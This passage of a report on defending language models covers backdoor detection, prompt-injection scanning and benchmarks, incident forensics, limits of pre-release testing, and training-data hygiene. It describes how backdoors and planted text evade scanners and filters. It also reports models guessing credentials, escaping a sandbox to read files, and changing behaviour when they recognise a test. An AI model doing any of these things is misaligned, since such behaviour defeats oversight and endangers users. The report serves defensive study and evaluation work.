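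4. It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate, and flags the model if any candidate changes them enough.

The score in the third step is a loss, so a low value is suspicious. For a candidate *x* and a set of test questions *P*, it is:

$$
L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]
$$

Each term measures one effect of a real trigger. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how strongly the question's tokens draw on the candidate trigger's tokens. This link is weak in a backdoored model because the model processes the trigger almost separately. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures the output's unpredictability, which falls when a trigger forces a set reply. $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how probable the model's normal answer remains. The Greek letters are the terms' weights.

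The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, two of which they had downloaded from a public repository. It caught 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed reply and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time.

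Most misses happened because the recurring strings didn't include the trigger or the scoring step ranked it too low. In one success, the scanner returned a phrase that didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers inserted as fingerprints to identify a model.

The method works only if the model has memorised its poison in a form that the chat marker can draw out. The researchers assumed that the attacker had used fine-tuning, where the poison is usually in chat format. The declarations that Hu's team hid in pretraining data look like manual pages, so the marker might never draw them out, and nobody seems to have tested this. The study's 27 test questions were simple and would probably not expose a backdoor that acts only when an agent is running commands. A defender could replace them, but would need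 some idea of what to test for.

### Comparing the model with a clean one

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for backdoors triggered by a topic or an attitude, which may not leave any recurring string to find. Their method needs a second model that the defender believes to be clean. The defender runs about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and records its activations. The clean model then trains to reproduce them:

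$$
\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\big\lVert h_l^{\text{clean}(\theta)}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\rVert^2
$$

Here *h<sub>l</sub>*(*x*) is the activations at layer *l* for prompt *x*, *N* is the number of prompts, and θ is the clean model's weights, which training adjusts. Because the ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The defender then gives both models a wider range of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

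The gap is largest on the trigger itself but also unusually large on related prompts, so the defender can get close to the trigger without guessing it. One backdoor responded to messages expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. When the researchers tested 518 groups of ten prompts, the group that was merely about Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above normal, and the group about an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.74. Neither group would have activated the backdoor, but someone who saw both among the highest scores might work out the trigger. If the scores follow a bell curve, one or two of the 518 groups would reach 2.74 by chance, but a score of 6.06 is very unlikely to be chance.

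Haselhorst and colleagues graded each ranking on a scale where 1 means the groups most closely related to the trigger come first. Their eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random orderings averaged 0.16 to 0.31. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and a defender with an ordinary collection of prompts might have nothing so close.

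The method is weakest on triggers that are arbitrary strings, because they have no related topics that could reveal them. It also produces a ranking even for a clean model, so a person has to judge whether the top of the list looks suspicious. Two models from different companies may differ on sensitive questions just because their developers trained them to refuse in different ways.

This makes it a useful complement to the Microsoft scanner, which works best on fixed strings. Haselhorst and colleagues checked whether one of their own backdoored models had memorised its poisoned training data and found only weak evidence that it had. The leak that the Microsoft scanner relies on may therefore be less common in backdoors triggered by meaning.

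### Training the model to name its trigger

A poisoned model has learned to produce a payload in response to a trigger, but it usually can't identify the trigger when asked. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tried to teach models to identify their triggers. They first fine-tuned each model on its original training examples together with reversed copies, in which the model had to reconstruct the request from the answer, but this hardly helped on its own.

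They then used reinforcement learning. The model received a description of the payload and a request without the trigger, and had to guess what the trigger might be. The researchers added each guess to ten other requests and counted how often it caused the bad behaviour in a frozen copy of the model. With $R_{\text{attack}}$ for that share and $R_{\text{length}}$ for a bonus that favours short guesses, the reward was:

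$$
R = \frac{R_{\text{attack}} + R_{\text{attack}} \cdot R_{\text{length}}}{2}
$$

A short guess that has no effect gets no reward. Good guesses were very rare at first, so the software saved them and reused them in later rounds. In four of the five models, the reward then jumped from almost zero to a high level within a short stretch of training.

Afterwards, the best of five guesses overlapped with the true trigger by 54% to 100% on average, up from less than 1%. The researchers gave the recovered triggers to another model, which checked incoming prompts for them. For each backdoor, this model correctly classified 89% to 100% of a test set of 100 poisoned and 100 harmless prompts.

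The fifth model, which wrote insecure code, improved more gradually because ordinary phrases kept turning up that also led to insecure code, though nobody had planted them. A clean model might have similar weaknesses, so finding a phrase that causes bad behaviour doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor.

The three methods need very different amounts of access:

| Method | What the defender needs | Models with backdoors | Clean models |
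|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The weights | Flagged 41 of 47, from 270 million to 14 billion parameters | Flagged none of 13 |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | The weights, a clean model, ordinary prompts and enough computing for a short training run | Beat random ordering on all eight, from 7 to 9 billion parameters | Gives a ranking, with no verdict to count |
| Shen and colleagues | The weights, the fine-tuning data, knowledge of the payload and enough computing for reinforcement learning | Recovered at least half the trigger, on average, in all five, from 7 to 8 billion parameters | None in the test |

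A company that rents a model through an interface can't use any of these methods and has to rely on the developer. A company that downloads an open model could use the first two, but it rarely has the fine-tuning data needed for the third.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may never find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of computing would reveal, if certain widely trusted cryptographic assumptions are true. Their proofs concern classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories.

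"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes one backdoor that works with any classifier. The trainer builds in a check for a digital signature, and the model misbehaves only when the input carries a valid one. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the clean one. An inspector with access to the network itself might notice the added signature check.

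A second construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. The trainer draws some of the network's supposedly random weights from a subtly altered distribution, which is believed to be computationally infeasible to tell apart from the normal one. But the proof covers only a few simple kinds of network that keep many weights at their random starting values, and large language models are not among them.

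Both constructions assume the attacker controls the training process, but someone who can only add documents to a corpus doesn't have that control. The proofs also don't imply that backdoors from ordinary data poisoning are undetectable. A signature check accepts only an exact match, while the backdoors in Microsoft's tests often responded to fragments of the trigger. A defender may also be able to stop a backdoor from working without finding it, possibly by averaging a classifier's answers over slightly altered versions of each input, which the paper discusses.

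### Reading outside content

A keyword scan takes the least computation of any way to find planted text. Khodayari and colleagues considered machine-learning detectors but found that they required too much computation for more than a billion pages. They chose an algorithm that searches each page for thousands of phrases in a single pass. It flagged 20,350 pages in Common Crawl, of which 9,676 contained a real injection. Two reviewers separated the real injections from the rest by grouping similar matches and looking at how each page used the phrase.

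A keyword scan can't find wording that isn't on its list. Document scanners are usually language models that read a text for its meaning and judge whether it is meant to instruct an AI system. The best one Pulipaka's team tested was nearly perfect, though only on a small set of templates.

Text that reads like a legitimate rule is much harder to detect. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) wrote 70 fake company policies that told agents to include customer identifiers in reports. A scanner trained to recognise memory poisoning missed 65 of them at every point the researchers checked, including when the documents entered the store and when the agents retrieved them. The researchers' set of scanners caught every example of two older attacks. The researchers had designed the policies to get past such filters, so 65 out of 70 isn't a typical miss rate, but the result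 does show that scanners can look for the style of an attack and miss its effect. To recognise a fake policy, a scanner would need to compare it with the company's real ones.

Another approach examines the agent's actions. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a check that runs before an agent uses a tool, to determine whether the action was prompted by the user's request or by something the agent has read. Normally, the user supplies the purpose and a web page supplies details such as a price or an address. If a page leads an agent to buy a licence that the user never mentioned, the purpose came from the page. The distinction is less clear when a user asks an agent to follow company policy, because a retrieved document is then supposed to determine what the agent does.

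### Twelve million false alarms

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when what it is looking for is rare. Let π be the share of pages with an injection, *s* the share of these that the scanner catches, and *f* the share of harmless pages that it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged page really has an injection is:

$$
P(\text{injection} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}
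$$

Khodayari's survey found 9,676 affected pages among 1.2 billion. A scanner that caught all of them but wrongly flagged 1% of the other pages would raise about 12 million false alarms, and only roughly one in 1,240 of its flags would be correct.

For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about eight in a million. The keyword scan came close, flagging 10,674 harmless pages, or about nine in a million. Its rate was this low because it looked only for very specific phrases, which also meant it missed an unknown number of other injections. To be 95% confident that a document scanner's false-alarm rate is below eight in a million, its makers would need to run it on about 370,000 harmless pages without one false alarm.

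A company can scan only the pages its agents open, which is manageable at, say, 100,000 pages a day. But if those pages resemble the web as a whole, the scanner will flag about 1,000 harmless pages a day and fewer than one real injection, so the share of correct flags is still 0.08%.

That share improves only if the agents encounter planted text more often than average, as they might in an inbox that anyone can write to or in search results that an attacker has manipulated. If one item in 1,000 contains an injection, about 9% of flags are correct. A scanner for attempted theft alone would do far worse, since just 13 of the survey's 15,387 instances were attempts to steal secrets or hidden instructions.

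How much a false alarm matters depends on how the flag is handled. Having staff investigate 1,000 flagged pages a day to find one injection would be impractical. But a harness could respond to each flag by removing the suspicious passage or asking for the user's approval before any payment in that session. A false alarm would then only remove a little harmless text or require an extra click, so a 1% error rate might be acceptable.

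Scanning a public collection of models raises the same problem. If 100 of a million models have backdoors, a scanner that catches 88% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 88 backdoored models and about 10,000 clean ones. Early scanners may wrongly flag more than 1% of clean models. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that rated clean models "suspicious" in a test on three backdoored and five clean models. During development, a harmless tutorial on a common way of encoding data caused one of its false alarms. A flagged model is easier to check if the scanner also returns a candidate trigger, because a reviewer can try the trigger on new prompts.

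### What a crawler doesn't receive

A scan of the web can also miss planted text because the crawler and the agent may receive different pages. A server that uses cloaking can recognise a well-known crawler and send it a clean copy. Even on sites that don't use cloaking, a crawler that saves only the page source misses text loaded by a script. Crawlers don't collect private emails, internal documents, pages behind a login or most tool descriptions. A crawler's copy may also be months old by the time an agent opens the live page.

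A scanner can check the exact text that the harness is about to put into the model's context. This works for every channel, and the page can't change between the scan and the reading. The scan doesn't help if the page contains only a trigger for a backdoor in the weights, like the bland passage that Boisvert's team used.

### A fixed file and a changing collection

Searching for a backdoor in a model's weights gets harder as the number of possible triggers grows, but the model stays the same. Several teams can study one file for months, and whatever they find applies to every exact copy. This makes it reasonable to use a lot of computing power to search a popular model.

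The work of searching for planted text grows with the amount of text and how often it changes. Checking one page takes little effort, and whoever checks it can see the whole instruction, but the result applies only to that version of the page. A company therefore has to continue scanning for as long as its agents read this kind of content.

A stored implant is in some ways the easiest kind to look for, because an agent's memory is readable and limited in size. The probes that Pulipaka's team trained could catch a poisoned document earlier, while the model is still reading it.

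Attackers who know how a detector works can design around it, so published detection rates are probably too high for a determined opponent.

### After the payload appears

If a backdoor has activated and the harness saved the full context, the trigger should be somewhere in that context. The defender can look for it by removing one part at a time and rerunning the model until the payload stops.

A defender who knows the trigger can build a much more reliable alarm. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German when a trigger appears. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations down into separate features. Some of these features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but they didn't always control the behaviour. An alarm based on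 a feature may therefore work even where switching off that feature doesn't stop the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that detectors of this kind need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender usually doesn't have beforehand.

Sometimes the defender knows the payload but not the trigger, for example because the harness recorded what the agent did but not what it read. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the payload to triggers with an ordinary meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded with simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The training method by Shen's team also starts from a known payload, so it might be more useful after an incident than before, if the developer still has the fine-tuning data.

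### Finding the cause from the logs

An agent that sent money to the wrong account could have a backdoor in its weights, a false note in its memory or a malicious page in its context. It could also have made a mistake without any tampering. Matsuoka notes that these causes can leave the same record of tool calls but require different evidence and repairs.

Ahad and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a company that guesses wrong. Customer identifiers keep appearing in its reports to the board. The company retrains the model and the problem stops, but it returns in the next reporting cycle because a fake policy is still in the document store. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) likewise warns that operators may retrain a model when they should quarantine its memory.

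Automated diagnosis can make the same mistake. Ahad's team ran an existing attribution method on the logs of 64 failures caused by poisoned memory, and it attributed every failure to the model. The method comes from research on finding which agent in a group made an error and at which step, so it was poorly suited to finding a bad document. Ahad's team also argues that for any series of session logs from an agent with a poisoned memory, a badly trained model with a clean memory could have produced identical logs. If so, no analysis of those logs alone can determine the cause.

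The argument doesn't apply to an investigator who can run experiments. The same team tested what the agents would have written without a given document, and this identified the responsible document 87.5% of the time with no false alarms. A similar approach could separate planted text from a weight backdoor:

| What the investigator reruns | Likely cause if the payload appears |
|---|---|
| The suspect model without the suspect text | The weights, or something else in the memory or harness |
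| A trusted model with the suspect text | The text, which probably contains the whole rule |
| The suspect model with the text rewritten to remove every instruction but keep its names, dates and topics | The weights, with the text supplying only the signal |

One rerun is rarely enough to reproduce a backdoor's behavior. The rare-string backdoor in Hu's largest model produced its command in 1.8% of single attempts, so an investigator would need about 165 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it again. Ten reruns without the payload are only weak evidence that there is no backdoor.

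Reruns also require evidence that may no longer exist. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears. The full context is among the first to disappear, usually when the request ends, unless the harness logged it. Document stores and agent memory last longer but keep changing. Weights and training data are the most stable, but they usually belong to the developer, so the company that first notices the harm often can't examine them. The developer may also have updated the model since the incident, so the investigator may unknowingly test a different one.

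Different parties can therefore reach different conclusions about the same incident. The authors imagine a financial assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer can trace this with high confidence to poisoned fine-tuning data. The firm using the assistant can show from its records that the retrieved documents don't reproduce the behaviour on their own. A regulator who sees only outputs can establish that the assistant behaved badly, but not why. The authors have not yet tried their procedure on a range of real investigations.

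When a system retrieves documents, an investigator can trace a bad output to one of them. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) points out that code-completion models have no record of retrieved documents, so an investigator has to look for the source in the training data.

Even when the logs identify the right part of the system, finding where the planted text came in can take hours. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an incident in which GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent, gave a user false information. The logs were enough to rule out manipulated web pages and an error by the model, leaving a poisoned document in the knowledge base as the remaining explanation. But they didn't record which code had loaded the document, and the program contained 1,518 places where that could have happened.

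The researchers built a tool, Origin, that sorts an application's entry points by the kind of source they read from, such as a knowledge base or the web. An analyst using it found the right entry point in all eight incidents they tried, across five applications. Origin works only on applications whose code fixes the order of steps in advance, so it doesn't cover agents such as OpenClaw, in which the model decides what to do next.

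## What testing before release can and cannot show

A tester working before release has to look for bad actions that haven't happened yet, while an investigator working after an incident has one to explain. If the model has a weight backdoor, it is already in the file being tested, but the test prompts may not include its trigger. An environmental implant may be text on a web page that an attacker hasn't written yet, so a test can only measure how readily the model follows text of that kind.

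A tester checks whether a model's weights contain a trigger, but for triggers in content, the tester measures how often an agent acts on them. That rate varies with the wording of the text, the harness and the number of attempts.

In practice, the contrast between weight backdoors and environmental implants is less sharp. A tester who can only send prompts gains little from the backdoor already being in the weights, because it stays inactive without the trigger. Some environmental implants also exist before release, since thousands of planted pages are already online. A developer that ships an agent with skills and startup files can read those files first. Developers can also measure susceptibility to data poisoning by poisoning a model of their own. An April 2026 post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes planting a backdoor in a classifier through its fine-tuning data and studying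 when it would escape testers who can only send inputs and read outputs. Still, a good enough inspection before release might find a weight backdoor, whereas no inspection could find a page that has not been written yet.

### A thousand clean trials

Suppose a tester runs *n* trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

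$$
(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}
$$

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, but only for inputs like those tested and only if the trials are independent.

For a weight backdoor, let *q* be the share of real requests that contain the trigger, *a* the failure rate on those, and *b* the failure rate on all the others. The overall failure rate is:

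$$
p = qa + (1-q)b
$$

A test set without the trigger measures only *b*, the rate at which a model produces the payload when the trigger is absent. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained never produced the payload on a standard set of command-line requests, and their capability scores looked normal. A tester who ran 1,000 such requests would correctly conclude that *b* was below 0.3%. But with the ordinary trigger, the largest model produced the payload at a rate (*a*) of 50.9%.

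Drawing the test prompts from real traffic doesn't help much if the trigger is rare. If one request in 100,000 contains it and the payload follows half the time, the overall failure rate would be 0.0005%, well within the tester's bound. A sample of 1,000 requests would almost certainly miss the backdoor, but a service handling ten million requests a day would produce the payload about 50 times daily.

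A test of planted text measures the average success rate of the wordings the tester collected, while an attacker looks for the wording that works best. If one wording in 10,000 always worked, a tester who tried 1,000 at random would have a 90% chance of missing every such wording. An attacker who found one could use it on every page.

Repeated trials can also make a test look larger than it is. In one browser test, Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 110 simulated environments with its strongest safeguards on, and none succeeded. Treating all 1,100 attempts as independent gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the success rate. But attempts in the same environment tend to succeed or fail together, so counting only the 110 environments gives a bound of 2.7%.

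### Injection scores for recent models

By 2025, governments were measuring how easily AI agents could be hijacked. In September of that year, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Agents running DeepSeek R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents running the US frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

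CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute helped the security company Gray Swan with a benchmark based on public competitions. Participants tried to make agents leak data, destroy files or move money by planting instructions in content the agents read. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of these competitions. For the benchmark's current version, Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that worked across several models and sorted them into 37 scenarios.

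Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports an attack success rate against Fable 5.1 of 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. The rates for Opus 5 were 0.4% and 4.8%. With 15 attempts, the rate for the most resistant model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

These scores depend on which attacks the test includes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0% with 15 attempts for Opus 5 at its launch in July. The rate had more than doubled by September, when Anthropic's results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The new test set-up also sent some requests to an older model, and this may have contributed to the increase.

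The number of attempts matters at least as much. VentureBeat reported that when Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had carried the same 17.8% risk, 25 attempts would have produced a success more than 99% of the time. Some scenarios must therefore have been far harder than others, and in about a fifth of them, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. In a similar test in September, only two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded.

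### When the attacker improves

A fixed set of attacks can't show how well a model would resist an attacker who practises. Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, a Gray Swan tool that trains an attacking system on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. The attacker then gets 200 attempts at each scenario against the new models. For the September tests, Gray Swan added a stronger attacker that had trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. "Probes" are an extra safeguard that inspects tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

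| Model, with extended thinking | Earlier attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% (31 of 40) | 56.9% (38 of 40) | 12.8% (36 of 40) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% (31 of 40) | 86.9% (40 of 40) | 34.1% (39 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% (27 of 40) | 90.9% (40 of 40) | 18.2% (40 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.5% (36 of 40) | 15.8% (35 of 40) |

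Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker and much less safe against the stronger one. A buyer who chose between them using the earlier test might have picked the wrong model.

Anthropic regards the stronger test as very generous to the attacker, who trains on the test's own scenarios. Real attackers don't usually know the target's set-up, and repeated attempts make them easier to catch. But a real attacker can practise on the released model itself, while this one had practised only on its predecessors. The 56.9% result shows that much better attacks can exist even when scores on the benchmark are low, but it is not a forecast of real attacks.

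The results for Fable 5.1 also include answers from the older Opus 4.8, which responds in its place when a classifier flags a request as a possible cybersecurity danger. This happened with about 64% of requests in the stronger test. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so every success recorded against it was against Opus 4.8. If those 2,826 requests were representative, Fable 5.1's own failure rate would be below about 0.1%, but the classifier may have diverted the stronger attacks to Opus 4.8.

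People use a model through its harness, so a test of the model alone can overstate or understate the risk. In the browser test, 2.6% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without the extra safeguards. None succeeded with "auto mode", which adds the probes and a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. A company that connects the same model to its own harness may have neither the probes nor the classifier, and should probably plan around the 2.6% figure.

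Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, reports that the model performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions.

### Does near-immunity make unknown pages unimportant?

Testers can't see the pages an agent will read next year, but that may not matter if the model almost never obeys planted text. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic calling Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". *The Decoder* reported that no attack had worked on it in 129 browser scenarios, although OpenAI had acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

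The objection is largely right for crude text and a single user. Most planted pages copy old phrases that don't work on current models, so a person whose agent opens one faces little risk.

Repeated exposure weakens it. Take an agent that reads a busy inbox and receives one malicious email a day, each with an independent 0.1% chance of working, which is the single-attempt rate for Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's benchmark. The chance that at least one works within a year is:

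$$
1 - (1 - 0.001)^{365} \approx 31\%
$$

If an attacker sends one malicious email a day to an inbox that an AI agent reads, and each has a 0.4% chance of success, which is the rate for Opus 5, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 77%. At a rate of 0.1%, a company with 1,000 such inboxes should expect about 365 successful attacks a year. The 77% figure assumes that attempts are independent. Real emails would not be fully independent, and an attacker who sent the same failed message every day would succeed less often. But the benchmark suggests that varied attacks come fairly close to independence. For Opus 5, independence would predict a 5.8% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, and Gray Swan measured 4.8%.

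The average rate is also a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who tests an email privately and sends it only once it works. Anthropic points out that one email can go to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. Less than six weeks after Cherny's remark, the stronger Shade attacker succeeded in 91% of its attempts on Opus 5 without probes. Low susceptibility still helps because it makes attackers work harder and stops most of the malicious text already online, but it doesn't justify letting an agent take irreversible actions without approval.

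### Who checks for weight backdoors

No developer appears to publish a score for weight backdoors comparable to its injection scores. Anthropic's September card has long sections on injection, alignment and the review of training data, but none on backdoors or data poisoning. It mentions cleaning the training data by removing duplicates and classifying documents, but does not report a search for planted triggers.

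Anthropic treats the risk as real. In its February 2026 report on Opus 4.6, quoted by NDTV, the company says it expects backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch". A related Anthropic report lists poisoning the training data of future models among the ways a misaligned model could do serious damage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, but acknowledges that misbehaviour limited to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. The estimate is useful, but outsiders can't check it the way they can rerun a benchmark.

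Reviewing training records can uncover problems that behavioural tests miss. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some computer-use exercises had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials, and that the model had started doing this in exercises that didn't reward it. Anthropic audited every exercise of that type and removed the faulty ones from later training runs. The same kind of review might find exercises that someone had deliberately poisoned.

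A model's ability to recognise tests makes clean results harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a November audit of Mythos 5.2 in which reviewers examined the model's internal activity. They judged that in 43% of the transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and had let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much the behaviour changed, or whether it changed for the better. An attacker might be able to use the same ability as part of a trigger, so that the payload appears only when the model thinks it is in real use.

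### What each kind asks of evaluators

Evaluators looking for a backdoor in a model's weights need access to those weights, and ideally a trusted model for comparison and records of the training data. If they can only chat with the model, they have to guess the triggers. They can guess much better if they take test inputs from the environment where the agent will work, such as its real file paths, supplier names, languages and tool settings. They can also set the system clock forward to test for date-based triggers.

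If someone had tested Hu's largest model on five software-setup requests with the company's name in a file path, they would have had about a 97% chance of seeing the payload at least once. Matsuoka points out that testing a model in a chat interface can't certify how it will behave in a different harness. The test should therefore include the tools the agent will have, though these can be fake.

To test for environmental implants, evaluators need attackers who adapt, many attempts per scenario, and results for both the bare model and the full harness. For an agent with memory, they also need tests that span several sessions, with the planted document removed before the final session.

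Such tests should also measure saving, retrieval and use separately, as Pulipaka and colleagues did. If a model rarely saves planted memories, a test of the whole sequence reveals little about how it would use one, and a later change to the harness could make saving more likely.

### Thirty days before release

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Thirty days is long enough to run every injection test in this section, and to scan a model's weights if government testers can access them. If they can only send prompts, they could miss a backdoor with an unusual trigger no matter how long they had.

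Testing for a fixed period before release is least effective against text that doesn't exist yet. Most of the planted pages online during the test would probably be gone a year later, and attackers would have written others. Tool services can change after they are reviewed, and an agent's memory starts to fill only once people use the agent.

Attackers also get better once they can study a public model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak, a way for users to get around a model's restrictions, led the US government to impose export controls on models Anthropic had already released. Fable 5 returned in July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The jailbreak was not a dormant trigger, but the controls and the repair both came after release.

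Some faults are present in a model at release but take months to find. A partner testing Fable 5.1 caught the model using a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside the sandbox, then discovered that Fable 5 had used the same flaw. Anthropic notes that outside evaluators caught this and other recent incidents, rather than its own tests.

Frequent releases make a single testing window harder to use well. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Outside evaluators, including METR and Frontier Design, tested Opus 5.5 before its release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). With a full 30-day window before each release, government testers would have had to start on Opus 5.5 nine days before they finished with Fable 5.1.

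A search for a weight backdoor can continue after release, but injection tests have to start again whenever the model, the harness or a connected service changes. Even when nothing has changed, they have to be repeated from time to time with newly written attacks. These tests can be small. If a change had raised the rate at which an agent obeys planted text to 1%, about 300 independent trials would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

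## How training data and agent surroundings are kept clean

Testing measures how well a model or an agent copes with planted material, while hygiene reduces how much of that material gets in and how much harm it can do. People who build and run AI systems can control what material enters, record where it came from, limit its effects, and keep the means to remove it. A careful accounts department does the same when it pays only approved suppliers, records who added each bank account, caps what one clerk can send, and keeps old ledgers so that it can undo a bad entry.

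### Records and fixed copies of training data

A source record shows where and when a developer got a document and what the developer's software did to it afterwards. The developer can also take a snapshot, which is a fixed copy of the whole dataset, and compute a hash of it to reveal any later change. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests entering the hash, before training starts, in a log that people can add to but not rewrite. If an insider later slipped documents into the dataset, its hash would no longer match the one in the log.

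A hash protects only against changes made after the snapshot. It would stop someone who buys an expired domain and serves new images from the old addresses, but it would not stop a poisoned comment that was already on the page when the crawler arrived.

Source records make poisoned data easier to remove, though they don't reveal which data is poisoned. If a developer discovers planted documents on a website, they can use the records to find every document taken from that site and every model trained on those documents. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) recommends signatures and source tracking for both data and model files, but calls preventing poisoning in large training pipelines an open challenge.

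A web page's address is not a precise enough record of who wrote its text, because strangers write parts of many pages. Graf and colleagues point out that current filters mostly judge a document as a whole, without separating an article from its comments. They suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, and giving less weight to pages that accept comments without a login. They also suggest comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating newly added user text as riskier. That comparison might also help against the Wikipedia attack, since an edit that a volunteer reverts within minutes would appear in one copy but not the next. Graf's team has not measured how well any of these ideas work.

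### What filters miss

Each common measure stops some kinds of poison and misses others.

| Measure | Poison it can stop | Poison it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed snapshot | Content that an attacker swaps in later | Anything already in the copy |
| Source records | Documents from a site or supplier with a known problem | Poison from a source that the developer still trusts |
| Quality filters and rewriting | Gibberish | Declarations that read like ordinary manual pages |
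| Removing duplicate documents | Whole pages that an attacker copies | The same comment under many different articles |
| Searching for a known trigger or payload | Documents that contain it | Indirect poison like that of Bouaziz and colleagues, which contains neither |
| Screening recorded agent sessions | Some recordings with a visible injection | Recordings in which the harmful action looks routine |

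Filters do worst when no single example looks wrong. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had it give short answers to everyday requests from a set of 52,000. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target, using about 100 search patterns and three passes by a language model acting as judge. The remaining answers, such as a conversion of 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief. Other models trained on these answers still picked up the preference, even models made by a different company from the teacher's.

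After training on the Reagan data with a random tenth removed, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of answers to questions about its favourites. Filtering the data with a judge that knew exactly how the attack worked lowered the rate only to 64%, and having another model reword every answer lowered it to 60%. The judge flagged just 2.3% of the poisoned examples, although a less informed version caught every example of an ordinary backdoor that used an odd inserted word. None of the 11 defences the researchers tried reliably stopped the attack. They also built a version with a trigger, in which models favoured Catholicism more often when the prompt mentioned Reagan.

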